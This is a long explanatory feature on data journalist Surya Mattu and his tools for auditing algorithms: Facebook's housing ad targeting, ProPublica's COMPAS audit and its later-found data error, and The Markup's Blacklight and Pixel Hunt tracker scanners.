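# Surya Mattu on building tools to hold algorithmic systems accountable

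## Why Mattu thinks journalists must build their own instruments

Surya Mattu is an engineer and data journalist who builds software to investigate other software. Since the mid-2010s he has worked with reporters to examine the COMPAS scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, the categories Facebook sorts people into for advertisers, and the code websites use to pass information about their visitors to other companies. Throughout this work he argues that companies seldom have to disclose what their automated systems do to people, so journalists who want to know must build instruments to measure it themselves.

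Mattu came to journalism more or less by accident. After a master's degree in electronics and communications engineering at the University of Nottingham, he went to art school at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program. There he wrote a program that picked up the names of Wi-Fi networks that nearby devices had used before and were still broadcasting. He told the artist Angie Waller in *Surya Mattu* that one list of networks looked like his adviser's, so he emailed to suggest a meeting. The list belonged to the adviser's partner, danah boyd, who was just starting the Data & Society Research Institute. She invited him to apply for a fellowship, through which she put him in touch with Julia Angwin, an investigative reporter at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica.

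He went from ProPublica to Gizmodo's Special Projects Desk, then spent four years at The Markup, a newsroom that covers the effects of technology and that Angwin edited. In November 2022 he and the technologist Micha Gorelick started the Digital Witness Lab at Princeton University. David Krakow reported in *The Inception of CITP's Digital Witness Lab* that by February 2025 Mattu had left for Bloomberg News, where he works as a senior software engineer supporting the newsroom's investigations.

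Much of what Mattu has built is for algorithmic audits, which test what an automated system does to people by comparing its outputs across cases or groups. The auditor does not need to read any code. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, gave an automated job-interview program an answer in her own voice and then had a computer-generated voice read one. The program scored the artificial voice 2 percent higher, according to Storybench's *How To* (2022). A single trial is little evidence of how the program treats applicants in general, but it suggests that the score depended on something besides what the applicant said.

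In an outside audit, the auditor works without the company's cooperation or access to its internal data and code. Mattu likens the work to penetration testing, in which a firm hires friendly hackers to attack its systems because its engineers will not find every leak. He told Walt Hickey, in *Surya Mattu and Aaron Sankin on the perils of crime prediction algorithms*, that he hoped companies would start testing their products' effects on society in the same spirit, but that he did not see it happening as much as he would like.

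### The argument

Mattu thinks outsiders must investigate algorithmic systems because proprietary software hides how they make decisions. An employer's software may discard a résumé, for example, or Facebook's may withhold a housing advertisement from some groups of people. When Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) launched the lab, Mattu said that no regulation required companies to reveal how such systems work or what results they produce at scale. A law that forbids a harm does not provide this information. In his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023), he gave the example of HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, which was already in force when he and his colleagues found a third of top hospitals' websites sending patient data to Facebook.

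The harm is also hard for any one user to see. People who are never shown an apartment listing on Facebook see other ads instead and have no reason to complain. Diane Houk, a lawyer who sued Facebook on behalf of the National Fair Housing Alliance, told PropublicA (2018) that the victim of this kind of discrimination "has no way to know" about it. People can detect the pattern only by comparing what many users receive, or by posing as an advertiser and trying to buy the discriminatory ad.

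Mattu says a journalist's job is to "audit power", and he argues that reporters have had to change their methods because power has moved into algorithms. They have built their instruments from ordinary browser software that nobody designed for holding companies to account. Browser add-ons, the small programs people use to block ads or store passwords, can also let volunteers copy what a platform shows them. Developer tools, which programmers use to debug their own web pages, also show the data that a page sends elsewhere.

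Finally, Mattu argues that algorithms let technology companies avoid answering for the harm they cause. In *Big Tech Needs Persistent Monitoring* (2021), an interview with Angwin for The Markup, he said that before algorithms, a reporter who found a harm usually also found a person responsible, who then had to answer for it. Taken literally, the contrast is too sharp, since people still write, approve and sell the software. Facebook's defense in the housing cases, that advertisers and not the company had to obey the law, also placed the blame on people rather than on an algorithm. The more useful part of Mattu's point is that once reporters have published a finding, a second measurement can show that the company knew of the harm and left it in place.

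### Facebook's housing advertisements

Mattu uses the term "persistent monitoring" for measuring a system repeatedly to see whether a harm already reported is still happening. He traces the idea to one long-running story. In 2015 he worked out how to collect all the advertising categories Facebook had assigned him to. Angwin recalled in The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020) that Mattu and a ProPublica colleague, Terry Parris Jr., noticed Facebook had given both of them an "African American ethnic affinity", though neither is Black. Mattu then built a Chrome extension that let people see their own categories. Nieman Lab covered its release in September 2016.

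Facebook already showed each user this list, deep in its settings, as ProPublica acknowledged in *What Facebook Knows About You*. The extension also let readers rate the entries for accuracy and send them to reporters, who could then compare many people's lists with each other and with the 1,300 or more categories that Facebook sold to advertisers. ProPublica soon counted nearly 50,000 categories in which Facebook placed its users.

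None of this yet showed discrimination. Then Rachel Goodman, a civil rights lawyer, called Angwin and pointed out that advertisers could use the racial categories to break federal law. To test this, Angwin and Parris bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories that targeted house hunters and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanics. ProPublica reported in October 2016 that Facebook had approved the ad in 15 minutes. The purchase proved that Facebook would accept such an ad, but it could not show how many landlords had placed one.

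The next month, Facebook said it would stop advertisers from filtering by ethnicity in housing, employment and credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). In February 2017 it announced a system to catch violations. That November, Angwin and two colleagues bought more than a dozen housing ads that excluded groups protected by the Fair Housing Act. Facebook approved them, one in under two minutes, and then apologized for "a technical failure", ProPublica reported. Facebook also disabled the option to exclude racial groups until it could prevent misuse, Fortune (2017) reported.

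By March 2018 the racial exclusions were gone from housing ads, but ProPublica could still exclude people interested in Telemundo, the Spanish-language television network. Facebook removed its racial categories for all ads in August 2020, a week after The Markup asked about a job ad that used one. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) described advertisers reaching Black users through interests such as "Gospel music" and "Black History Month". None of the ads The Markup found appeared to violate civil rights law.

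In Mattu's summary, Facebook kept claiming to fix the problem "and then didn't". The 2017 retest fits that description well. The later episodes fit it less well, because Facebook did remove what reporters had complained about, but other ways to get a similar result remained. If anything, the later episodes are a stronger reason to measure again, since a company can do exactly what it promised while the harm continues.

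The most recent round shows how technical such checking has become. In June 2022 the government sued Meta, as Facebook's parent company had by then renamed itself, alleging that the algorithms that choose who receives housing ads relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta settled, paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and built what it calls the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

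The system measures impressions, meaning single showings of an ad. It compares each group's share of an ad's impressions with a baseline, which is the group's share of all ad impressions among the people the advertiser targeted over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the baseline is 50 percent men and 50 percent women and the ad went 40 percent to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. Meta must keep the variance by gender at or below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions.

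In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this from outside by running the same real-world ads in pairs, with and without the system. Variance fell, but the ads run with the system reached fewer different people for the same money. The settlement permits this because it counts showing an ad again to the same person as much as showing it to someone new. The official reviewer, whom Meta pays, recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies and receives no information on costs, so its checks could not have revealed the loss of reach. The review was also temporary, as the Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026.

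### Carelessness or complexity

At NICAR, a data-journalism conference, in March 2022, Mattu said that people focus too much on how complex algorithms are. He said the actual harm lies in "laziness, incompetence" and a failure to make sure data is clean.

The first housing ads support his view. After losing a lawsuit under the Fair Housing Act in 1989, The New York Times agreed to review ads before accepting them. By 2016 it used automated checks for phrases such as "whites only" and had people review subtler ones. Facebook approved an ad whose settings openly excluded three ethnic groups, and explaining that approval doesn't require a theory of machine learning.

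PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, is a more awkward case for him. Its developers had published the core of the algorithm, which uses only the type, time and place of reported crimes. Mattu, Aaron Sankin and their colleagues at The Markup analyzed 5.9 million of its predictions across 38 jurisdictions and found that they fell disproportionately on low-income Black and Latino neighborhoods. Complexity had little to do with this disparity, and cleaner data would not have fixed it. Sankin told Hickey that Black, Latino and low-income people tend to report crimes at higher rates, and that officers see more crime where they patrol. By Mattu's account, the company had looked into the problem and decided to leave it alone, partly because a correction might make the predictions less accurate, so "laziness" seems the wrong word.

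Complexity matters more when the skew is unintended and nobody can find its cause. Sankin's example was Twitter, which disclosed in 2021 that its system was amplifying right-wing content more than centrist or left-wing content and that it could not work out why. On the NICAR panel, Schellmann said that developers of deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, often do not know how these systems reach a decision.

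Meta's ad delivery is another example. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an auction in which an ad's chances depend partly on a learned estimate of how likely that person is to click or otherwise respond. Earlier audits that Imana and colleagues cite found that ads skewed by gender and race at this stage even when the advertiser had targeted everyone alike. Deleting a targeting category would therefore not remove this skew.

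An outside audit can still detect such a skew, because auditors can compare outputs without understanding how the system works. Fixing it is harder. A company can add a missing check once somebody points it out, but Meta had to build a new system to correct a learned skew, and that system had side effects of its own. So Mattu's claim holds for much of what he and his colleagues exposed, but it is too broad as an account of algorithmic harm. He may have come to think so too. In his Senate statement the next year, he said he expected the worst effects of artificial intelligence to arise indirectly, as companies build it into existing products, and that simple browser tools would not be enough to study them.

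### Between the university and the newsroom

Academic researchers and journalists both face obstacles to doing this kind of work. Mattu told Krakow that academic researchers do precise, peer-reviewed work, but their field rewards them more for publishing in journals than for affecting public policy. Most journalists do not know how algorithms make decisions. Angwin has also said that persistent monitoring tools are expensive to build.

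Mattu tried to join the two in the Digital Witness Lab. Its engineers would design software and hardware to capture data from platforms, and reporters would work with them on stories, at first in India and Brazil. The data would come from people who donated it, automated collection and public records requests. The first project, WhatsApp Watch, monitored political messages in group chats.

The housing story supports his diagnosis up to a point. Houk said that fair housing advocates learned of the problem only when ProPublica reported it, and that they then copied its technique by buying test ads through invented housing companies. A journal article might not have reached them so quickly. But academics isolated the skew in ad delivery and tested Meta's remedy, with a patience that few newsrooms could match. The argument establishes that someone outside the company must do the measuring. It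 supports giving that job to a journalist only when the finding must reach the public to have any effect, and Mattu himself usually mentions researchers and community advocates alongside journalists.

He has since become more modest about what his work can achieve. In a conversation with Waller after he moved to Bloomberg, she recalled how little their reporting on Meta's collection of health and financial data had disturbed the company. Mattu replied that he had been "outcome driven" when he started in journalism. He now cares more about the process of making things, and thinks the work leaves the world "a little less terrible" even when he cannot control what comes of it.

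## Publishing the data and code: the COMPAS audit

ProPublica's audit of COMPAS has remained relevant longer than most journalism, largely because other people could reanalyze its data. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Jeff Larson, Mattu and Lauren Kirchner, reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Alongside the story, they linked to their full data and an explanation of their analysis. The company that makes COMPAS used the data to respond to them, and three years later an economist used it to find a serious mistake in their work.

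### How the reporters built the dataset

Most defendants who enter the jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe (now Equivant), which makes the software, does not disclose how it weighs the answers. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the algorithm can therefore be assessed for bias only by its results. So the reporters had to find out each person's score and what the person did afterward.

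The reporters chose Broward County because it is large and uses COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. After a public records request, the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They set aside scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. Then they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelled names and wrong dates led to some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found an error rate of 3.75 percent.

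They took their definition of reoffending from Northpointe, whose guide describes the score as predicting a new misdemeanor or felony within two years, so they counted a new arrest within two years. They left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes committed before the assessment. Court records show arrests and charges, and police never learn of many crimes, so every figure for "reoffending" in this dispute measures rearrest.

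### The error rates

For the best-known part of the analysis, the reporters kept 7,214 people for whom they believed they had two years of records. They combined medium and high scores (5 to 10) into one "higher risk" group, because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. These are the counts for Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
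|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated as higher risk. It was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of rearrested people who had received a low score, was higher for white defendants, at 48 percent (461 of 966), than for Black defendants, at 28 percent (532 of 1,901).

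The same table shows much more similar results for Black and white defendants when they are grouped by score. Of those with a higher-risk score, 63 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants and 59 percent of the 854 white defendants were arrested again. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. ProPublica printed it alongside the error rates, so readers could already find the company's main defense in the reporters' own tables.

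ProPublica took its simple method from a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release program. That study had found a similar gap in another risk test. ProPublica added a much larger set of cases, which anyone could download.

### Two replies from ProPublica's data

*COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a teaching case from the City University of New York, points out that Northpointe rejected the charge of bias but did not dispute the numbers. The company argued that a fair score should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race, and that COMPAS met this test because similar shares of Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended.

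In September 2016, two criminal justice researchers and an official of the federal courts' administrative office published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp thanked the reporters for releasing their data and reanalyzed it with some of ProPublica's own code. They checked COMPAS for bias as psychologists check an exam, by asking whether a given score predicts the same result for each group. Among Black defendants, a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a 70 percent chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Among white defendants, the chance was 69 percent. Once they accounted for a defendant's score, race did not significantly improve the prediction. They concluded that ProPublica had no evidence of racial bias.

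Some of their objections are sound. ProPublica based its claim that the score worked differently for Black and white defendants partly on a result with a p-value of 0.0578. That misses even the usual cutoff of 0.05, and a stricter cutoff would have been appropriate for a sample of more than 10,000 people.

Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had used two risk groups when COMPAS has three categories. They said the reporters should also have tried counting only "high" scores as a prediction of reoffending. With ProPublica's grouping, they got false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, close to the original figures. When they counted only "high" scores, the rates fell to 14 and 5 percent, but the ratio between them grew from about two to about three, which helped ProPublica's case.

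They also objected that Northpointe had developed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. This seems a better criticism of Broward County than of the audit, since the county used the scores on people awaiting trial anyway.

### Why equal predictive values and equal error rates conflict

In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest within two years, compared with 39 percent of white defendants. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why a gap like this causes trouble. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Then, for any group:

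FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Black defendants, the three terms on the right are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, which multiply to 0.448. For white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which multiply to 0.235. These products equal ProPublica's false positive rates because the formula follows from the definitions and holds for any table of this kind.

The formula is more useful for estimating how a different COMPAS could have performed. Suppose it had a predictive value of 61 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent for both groups, the levels ProPublica found for all defendants together. Only the first term would then differ between the groups, and the false positive rates would be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Most of the gap would remain, even though a higher-risk score would be equally predictive for both groups.

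If the designers equalized the error rates, again at the overall levels, a higher-risk score would be right about 67 percent of the time for Black defendants and 56 percent for white defendants. Northpointe could fairly say that the score meant different things for different races. No designer can make all three measures equal unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

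*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right. This is correct arithmetically, but it doesn't settle which measure should count for more when a court decides whom to jail. Larson said on the Data Stories podcast episode *Machine Bias with Jeff Larson* that when a result may send somebody to jail, one has to think about what a "failure mode" is. For a person in jail who would not have committed another crime, the failure is a false positive. But the predictive value is more useful to a judge reading one defendant's score.

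By the standard that Northpointe itself defended, Broward County's COMPAS scores overstated the risk that women posed. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 percent of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

The formula also takes the rearrest rates as given. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing. Flores and colleagues accept that these rates reflect the justice system as well as defendants' behavior, and they treat this as a reason not to blame COMPAS. But a court that jails people based on the score would still subject them to the effects of unequal policing.

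### The mistake in the files

The figures of 51 and 39 percent were also wrong, because ProPublica had made a mistake in choosing which people to keep. Matias Barenstein, a Federal Trade Commission economist who did this work independently, found the mistake by plotting the dates on which people in the file had taken the assessment (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019).

The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped such people from its data file if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. As a result, all 998 people in the file who were assessed after the cutoff were reoffenders.

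Without these 998 people, the number of defendants who reoffended within two years falls from 3,251 to 2,253, and their share of all defendants falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

The mistake did not change the false positive rates, which stay at 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk score. All 998 extra people had a new arrest, so they do not enter the calculation.

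False negative rates depend on people who reoffended, but taking out the reoffenders whom ProPublica should have removed barely changed these rates, because the remaining reoffenders had nearly the same mix of scores. Of the reoffenders who belonged in the file, 63 percent had a higher-risk score, compared with 62 percent of those who should have been removed.

The predictive values fell from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants, so about half the white defendants with a higher-risk score had no new arrest within two years. ProPublica's mistake had made higher-risk scores look more reliable than they were. It had also hidden some of the racial difference in predictive value, the measure Northpointe based its defense on. Low scores were more reliable than they had seemed, so the overall share of correct predictions hardly changed. The correction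 also makes the conflict in Chouldechova's formula slightly worse, because the corrected reoffending rates, 43 and 30 percent, are further apart than the original ones.

Northpointe had good reason to look for mistakes, but it used the file in its reply without noticing this one. Flores and colleagues also missed it, as did a growing number of researchers who, according to Barenstein, took the data "as is". Publishing the data allowed Barenstein to find the error, but it also let the error spread into other people's work for three years. ProPublica had released its underlying database as well as the finished spreadsheets, and one research team built its own files from that database. The team may have avoided the mistake that way, though it did not report it.

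### Mattu and the newsrooms on openness

Mattu has spoken about open methods mainly when discussing later work. In 2021, he told Hickey that the data from the PredPol investigation was on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for anyone who "wants to play with it". Mattu also made a data sheet with maps for each city, which local people could use without knowing statistics.

He put at least as much weight on stating the limits of an analysis. He said he and his colleagues were always explicit about what they could and couldn't say, and that he wished technology companies would do the same. He called the team "the Mr. Rogers of data", after the gentle host of an American children's television program, because they wanted to treat readers as able to follow something complicated. He thought that defining a problem precisely gives people more control over how they respond to it, even if the journalists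 cannot solve it.

The Markup required reporters to publish their data and code; Mattu did not invent the rule. Nieman Lab reports that Angwin and her colleague Nabiha Syed called this approach "The Markup Method", in which reporters build a dataset, invite outside experts and even the subjects of a story to challenge the findings, and then publish the data, the code and a detailed account of the method. Angwin argued in a 2023 column for The Markup that journalists have lost the public's trust and must work harder to prove what they report. She also advised them to be clear about what they do and don't know instead of debating whether they are objective. Emmanuel Martinez, for example, could not get applicants' credit scores for his investigation of mortgage approvals, so he listed their absence among the limitations of his analysis, which three federal agencies still cited.

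An outside review before publication might have caught some of the weaker statistics in the COMPAS audit. It probably would not have caught the 998 extra people, since Northpointe missed them even though it had the files. Publishing the data gives people more chances to find mistakes, because they keep using the files long after any review ends.

Mattu also released the code of Blacklight, his later tool for finding trackers on websites. Publishing data is harder when volunteers share it from their own accounts. The COMPAS data came from public records, but Mattu (2022) said in *Data journalists learn from photojournalists* that collecting data from social networks requires methods that keep it secure and protect the privacy of the people sharing it.

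### Influence on fairness research and auditing

Barenstein thought in 2019 that ProPublica's files were perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls COMPAS the field's most extensively studied case. Researchers have also used the data to study questions far from ProPublica's original one. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used it to show that developers could make an unfair model look fair under SHAP and LIME, two popular methods of explaining a model's decisions. In CUNY's teaching case, students still recalculate the error rates from the published tables.

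The popularity of the data is also a problem, because researchers who test new fairness methods on ProPublica's two-year file inherit its 998 extra reoffenders. This error matters most for methods that depend on predictive values or on how often each group reoffends. Even the corrected file is a narrow test, since it covers only one county, for people assessed over less than a year and a half, and records arrests, not crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses methods for separating cause from correlation to argue that the dataset itself contains racial bias and that models such as COMPAS make the bias worse. If so, a model could match these records very well and still be unfair.

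The Washington Post (2016) reported that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy over the audit in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court warned judges not to rely on a score alone. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats COMPAS as a case of "auditability gone wrong", because its maker kept the formula secret and gave outsiders no access, and calls ProPublica's work an "empirical audit by journalists". Both descriptions fit, since the reporters could measure the results through public records but could not trace a disparity to any particular question or weight.

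ProPublica's audit did not establish a standard method for other auditors. In a review of its first year of investigations, The Markup said there were still no agreed standards for assessing an algorithm independently, and that the work was even harder for journalists because companies do not invite them in.

The most searching criticism of the audit's influence comes from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the reporting, and the extensive research and advocacy that followed, made racial disparity the main question to ask about such systems. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no disparity, since courts would still have been jailing people for what they might do, based on a score that is hard to understand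 or challenge. He credits the wider movement with forcing companies to fix some discriminatory systems, but thinks it has done little to prevent harm overall.

Narayanan gives the example of software that screens job applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed "bias audits", but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product can predict who will do a job well. A program that scored applicants at random could pass a test for racial disparity.

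This is a fair criticism of what came after the COMPAS audit, but less so of the audit itself. ProPublica did test whether the scores worked, and found that only 20 percent of the people COMPAS rated as medium or high risk for violent crime were arrested for a new violent offense within two years. The racial gap in error rates drew far more attention than this result.

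## Blacklight and the Pixel Hunt: tools that show readers who is tracking them

Anyone could download the COMPAS data, but few of ProPublica's readers would have known what to do with it. Mattu also builds tools that readers can run themselves on things they use. He learned the value of such tools from his art-school Wi-Fi program.

Phones broadcast the names of old networks, which an engineering publication had described as a small glitch in a network protocol. Mattu told Angwin in their 2021 interview for The Markup that when he explained this to people, "their eyes would glaze over", but when he showed them the list from their own phone, they wanted to know how he had found an ex-partner's network. In 2016 the Whitney Museum in New York displayed the project in a show by the filmmaker Laura Poitras, where visitors could see what their phones were broadcasting.

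He did something similar with Herbivore, a 2017 program that displays the traffic of devices on a local network. He would open an app, show people the domains it contacted and ask them to guess which app it was. Facebook was easy to guess. When Waller guessed that an app that had made more than 60 requests was Google, he told her it was a subway map with a lot of ads.

When Angwin suggested a census of privacy across the web, which The Markup would run internally, Mattu argued for a live scanner that anyone could use, because he thought a census "was just not personal". He told Waller that he had no interest in the top million websites and wanted people to explore the ones they actually visited, as she had done with a site her child's school used. A live scanner also suits persistent monitoring, since anyone can scan the same site again a month later.

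Mattu's motto for this approach is "agency not apathy". His demonstrations are good evidence that people pay attention to their own data, but we can't tell from them whether anyone acted on it afterward.

### How Blacklight scans a website

Mattu led the team that spent 18 months building Blacklight, a scanner The Markup released in September 2020. The scanner looks for trackers, meaning code on a web page that sends information about the visitor to another company. A reader types in a website's address and usually gets a report within a minute.

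The Markup's *How We Built a Real-time Privacy Inspector* sets out the steps. Blacklight opens a "headless" browser, which works like an ordinary one but has no window, and gives it a fresh profile. The browser loads the site's home page and one other page, picked at random. Meanwhile Blacklight logs which scripts use browser functions that can help identify a visitor, and every request the pages make to other computers. It looks up the outside domains in a directory from the search company DuckDuckGo to find out who owns them. Then it runs its tests, closes the browser and produces the report. The original version had seven tests:

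| Test | What Blacklight looks for |
|---|---|
| Third-party cookies | Cookies from domains other than the site's own |
| Ad trackers | Requests to addresses on public lists of advertising and tracking code |
| Key logging | Typed text leaving the page before anyone submits it |
| Session recording | Scripts from companies known to record visitors' clicks, scrolling and typing |
| Canvas fingerprinting | Scripts that draw an image, usually invisible, and read it back, because each device draws it slightly differently |
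| Facebook pixel | Requests to Facebook in the format its tracker uses |
| Google Analytics remarketing | Requests that let a site advertise to its visitors elsewhere |

The last test came out of reporting by Aaron Sankin, who was writing the accompanying story. He called website operators, who were surprised that their sites set cookies from DoubleClick, Google's advertising service. They thought they had installed only Google Analytics, which counts visitors. Mattu said that to an engineer this was just another cookie, but it mattered enough to the story to get its own test.

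To test for key logging on a page with a form, such as a sign-up form, Blacklight fills in every field with preset values but never clicks the submit button. One value is the name "IdaaaaTarbell", a misspelled tribute to the investigative journalist Ida Tarbell. Blacklight then searches the page's outgoing requests for those values.

A script may disguise the text before sending it, so Blacklight also searches for four transformed versions. One is base64, a common way of encoding data, which turns the name into "SWRhYWFhVGFyYmVsbA==". The other three are hashes, fixed-length strings that are hard to turn back into the original text. But the same text always produces the same hash, so Blacklight can recognize the hash of a name it typed itself. The odd spelling of "IdaaaaTarbell" also makes it unlikely to turn up in a website's traffic by chance.

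A match is strong evidence that the page sent out what a visitor typed before the visitor agreed to send it. It doesn't show why, since a search box with autocomplete also sends text as the visitor types. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the page doesn't do this, because a script could disguise the text in a way Blacklight doesn't check for, or the form could be on a page Blacklight didn't open.

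### The 2020 survey and the tool's limits

For the launch, Mattu and Sankin ran Blacklight on the 100,000 most popular websites and captured data from 81,617 of them. Thirty percent had the Facebook pixel, 15 percent loaded session recorders and 4 percent logged keystrokes. Only 13 percent loaded no third-party cookies or tracking requests. These figures are from 2020 and cover only popular sites.

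Some of Blacklight's figures may be a little high. A website can see that Blacklight's visits come from Amazon's cloud, where many bots also run, and may respond with extra checks, such as canvas fingerprinting, which can be used to detect fraud. The team therefore scanned a random 1,000 of the sites again from a home connection in New York. The Markup called the two sets of results very similar, but all five measures it compared were higher from the cloud. Blacklight found canvas fingerprinting on 10 percent of sites from the cloud, compared with 8 percent from the home connection, and key logging on 6 percent, compared with 4 percent.

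The Markup advised readers to treat a scan as a first inspection and to follow up before making any definite claim. Blacklight cannot determine why a site uses a technique or what it does with the data, and it does not check whether the privacy policy discloses the tracking.

Blacklight ignores everything in an address after the domain, a more awkward limit for a tool that is supposed to be personal. Someone who enters the address of a hospital's appointment page gets a scan of the hospital's home page and a randomly chosen second page.

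Much of Blacklight's measuring technique came from Princeton. Narayanan, who has criticized the COMPAS audit's influence, had built a tool called OpenWPM there with Steven Englehardt, Gunes Acar and Dillon Reisman. Princeton researchers used it for years to study website tracking and found, among other things, that the Walgreens pharmacy site leaked prescription data. By The Markup's count, five of Blacklight's seven tests draw on this research. Mattu's team made such methods usable by people who would not install measurement software.

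### Who uses it

The Markup reported that Blacklight had completed 10 million scans by May 2023, seven million of them in the previous year. The total had passed 18 million by February 2026, according to The Markup's *Are TikTok and X tracking you across the internet?* (2026). These totals don't establish that the tool has "millions of users", as Waller described it, because one person can run many scans. Mattu and Sankin had used it to scan 100,000 sites, and The Markup believed in 2023 that others were also running automated scans on a large scale.

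Most of the uses The Markup has listed are professional. Human Rights Watch used Blacklight to examine how educational software treated children's privacy, and ProPublica found trackers on the sites of online pharmacies that sell abortion medication. Two reporters at Reveal found Facebook's pixel on the sites of hundreds of anti-abortion clinics. Sankin wrote a guide for readers who disliked what a scan turned up, but the number of scans doesn't show how many readers followed it. There is therefore much better evidence that Blacklight gave "agency" to reporters and researchers than to the readers Mattu had in mind.

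The Markup has kept the tool running since Mattu left. In February 2026, with help from five students at Brandeis University, it added tests for the TikTok and X pixels. The live tool, titled *A Real-Time Website Privacy Inspector*, now lists nine checks and still credits Mattu with the concept and development. Users can download an archive of the data that a site's pixels passed on. The published method for detecting session recorders relies on a list that Princeton researchers made in 2017, so it could miss newer recorders.

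### What the Pixel Hunt added

Website owners install the Meta Pixel, formerly the Facebook Pixel, to measure visits and target advertisements. Blacklight could detect the pixel on a page, but in 2020 Mattu still did not know what data the pixel sent to Facebook when real people logged in, filled out forms and bought things. In January 2022, he and Angwin started the Facebook Pixel Hunt with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed an add-on that copied the data the pixel sent to Meta as they browsed. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy credits a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Mayer with co-developing the tools.

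By April 25, 2022, this panel had 5,447 members, and 80 percent of them had come across the pixel, according to The Markup's *How We Built a Meta Pixel Inspector*. The add-on had recorded 2,635,130 "events", the packets of data that the pixel sends. An event can include the page's address, the text of a button and whatever else the website's owner chooses to add.

Meta has two main ways to connect an event to a person. If someone has logged in to Facebook, many browsers attach Facebook's cookies to the event. Otherwise the pixel can send a hash of the name or email address that the visitor typed into a form. Meta can match the hash against its own users because the same text always produces the same hash, which is also how Blacklight can recognize a hash of "IdaaaaTarbell".

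About 77 percent of the recorded events were of three types that the pixel sends by default. One is called "SubscribedButtonClick", but The Markup found that it also covers form submissions and clicks on many other buttons and links. Meta says websites must not send it sensitive data. That defense is weaker because the pixel reports which buttons people click by default, so a hospital can disclose an appointment request without anyone there deciding to.

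The Pixel Hunt's participants were volunteers using Firefox on desktop computers, and of those who answered the demographic questions, 79 percent were men and 78 percent were white. These limits rule out estimates for the whole population, but they matter much less for showing that a particular site sends particular data, since a single volunteer's browser can reveal that.

Any ad blockers the volunteers used would have stopped the pixel from sending data, so the study probably undercounted it. The add-on also did not record what people typed. The Markup could recognize personal details from a form when the pixel labeled them in Meta's standard format, but it could not automatically detect them when a website sent them with its own code.

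The most serious gap is that neither the add-on nor Blacklight can observe data that never passes through the browser. Meta offers an API (application programming interface) that lets a website's server send visitor data directly to Meta. A website could therefore remove the pixel and send the same information from its server without either tool detecting it.

### Hospitals and tax companies

Mattu and the reporter Colin Lecher published the first big finding in April 2022, that the US Department of Education's online application for student aid was sending applicants' personal data to Facebook. The department turned this off after The Markup contacted it.

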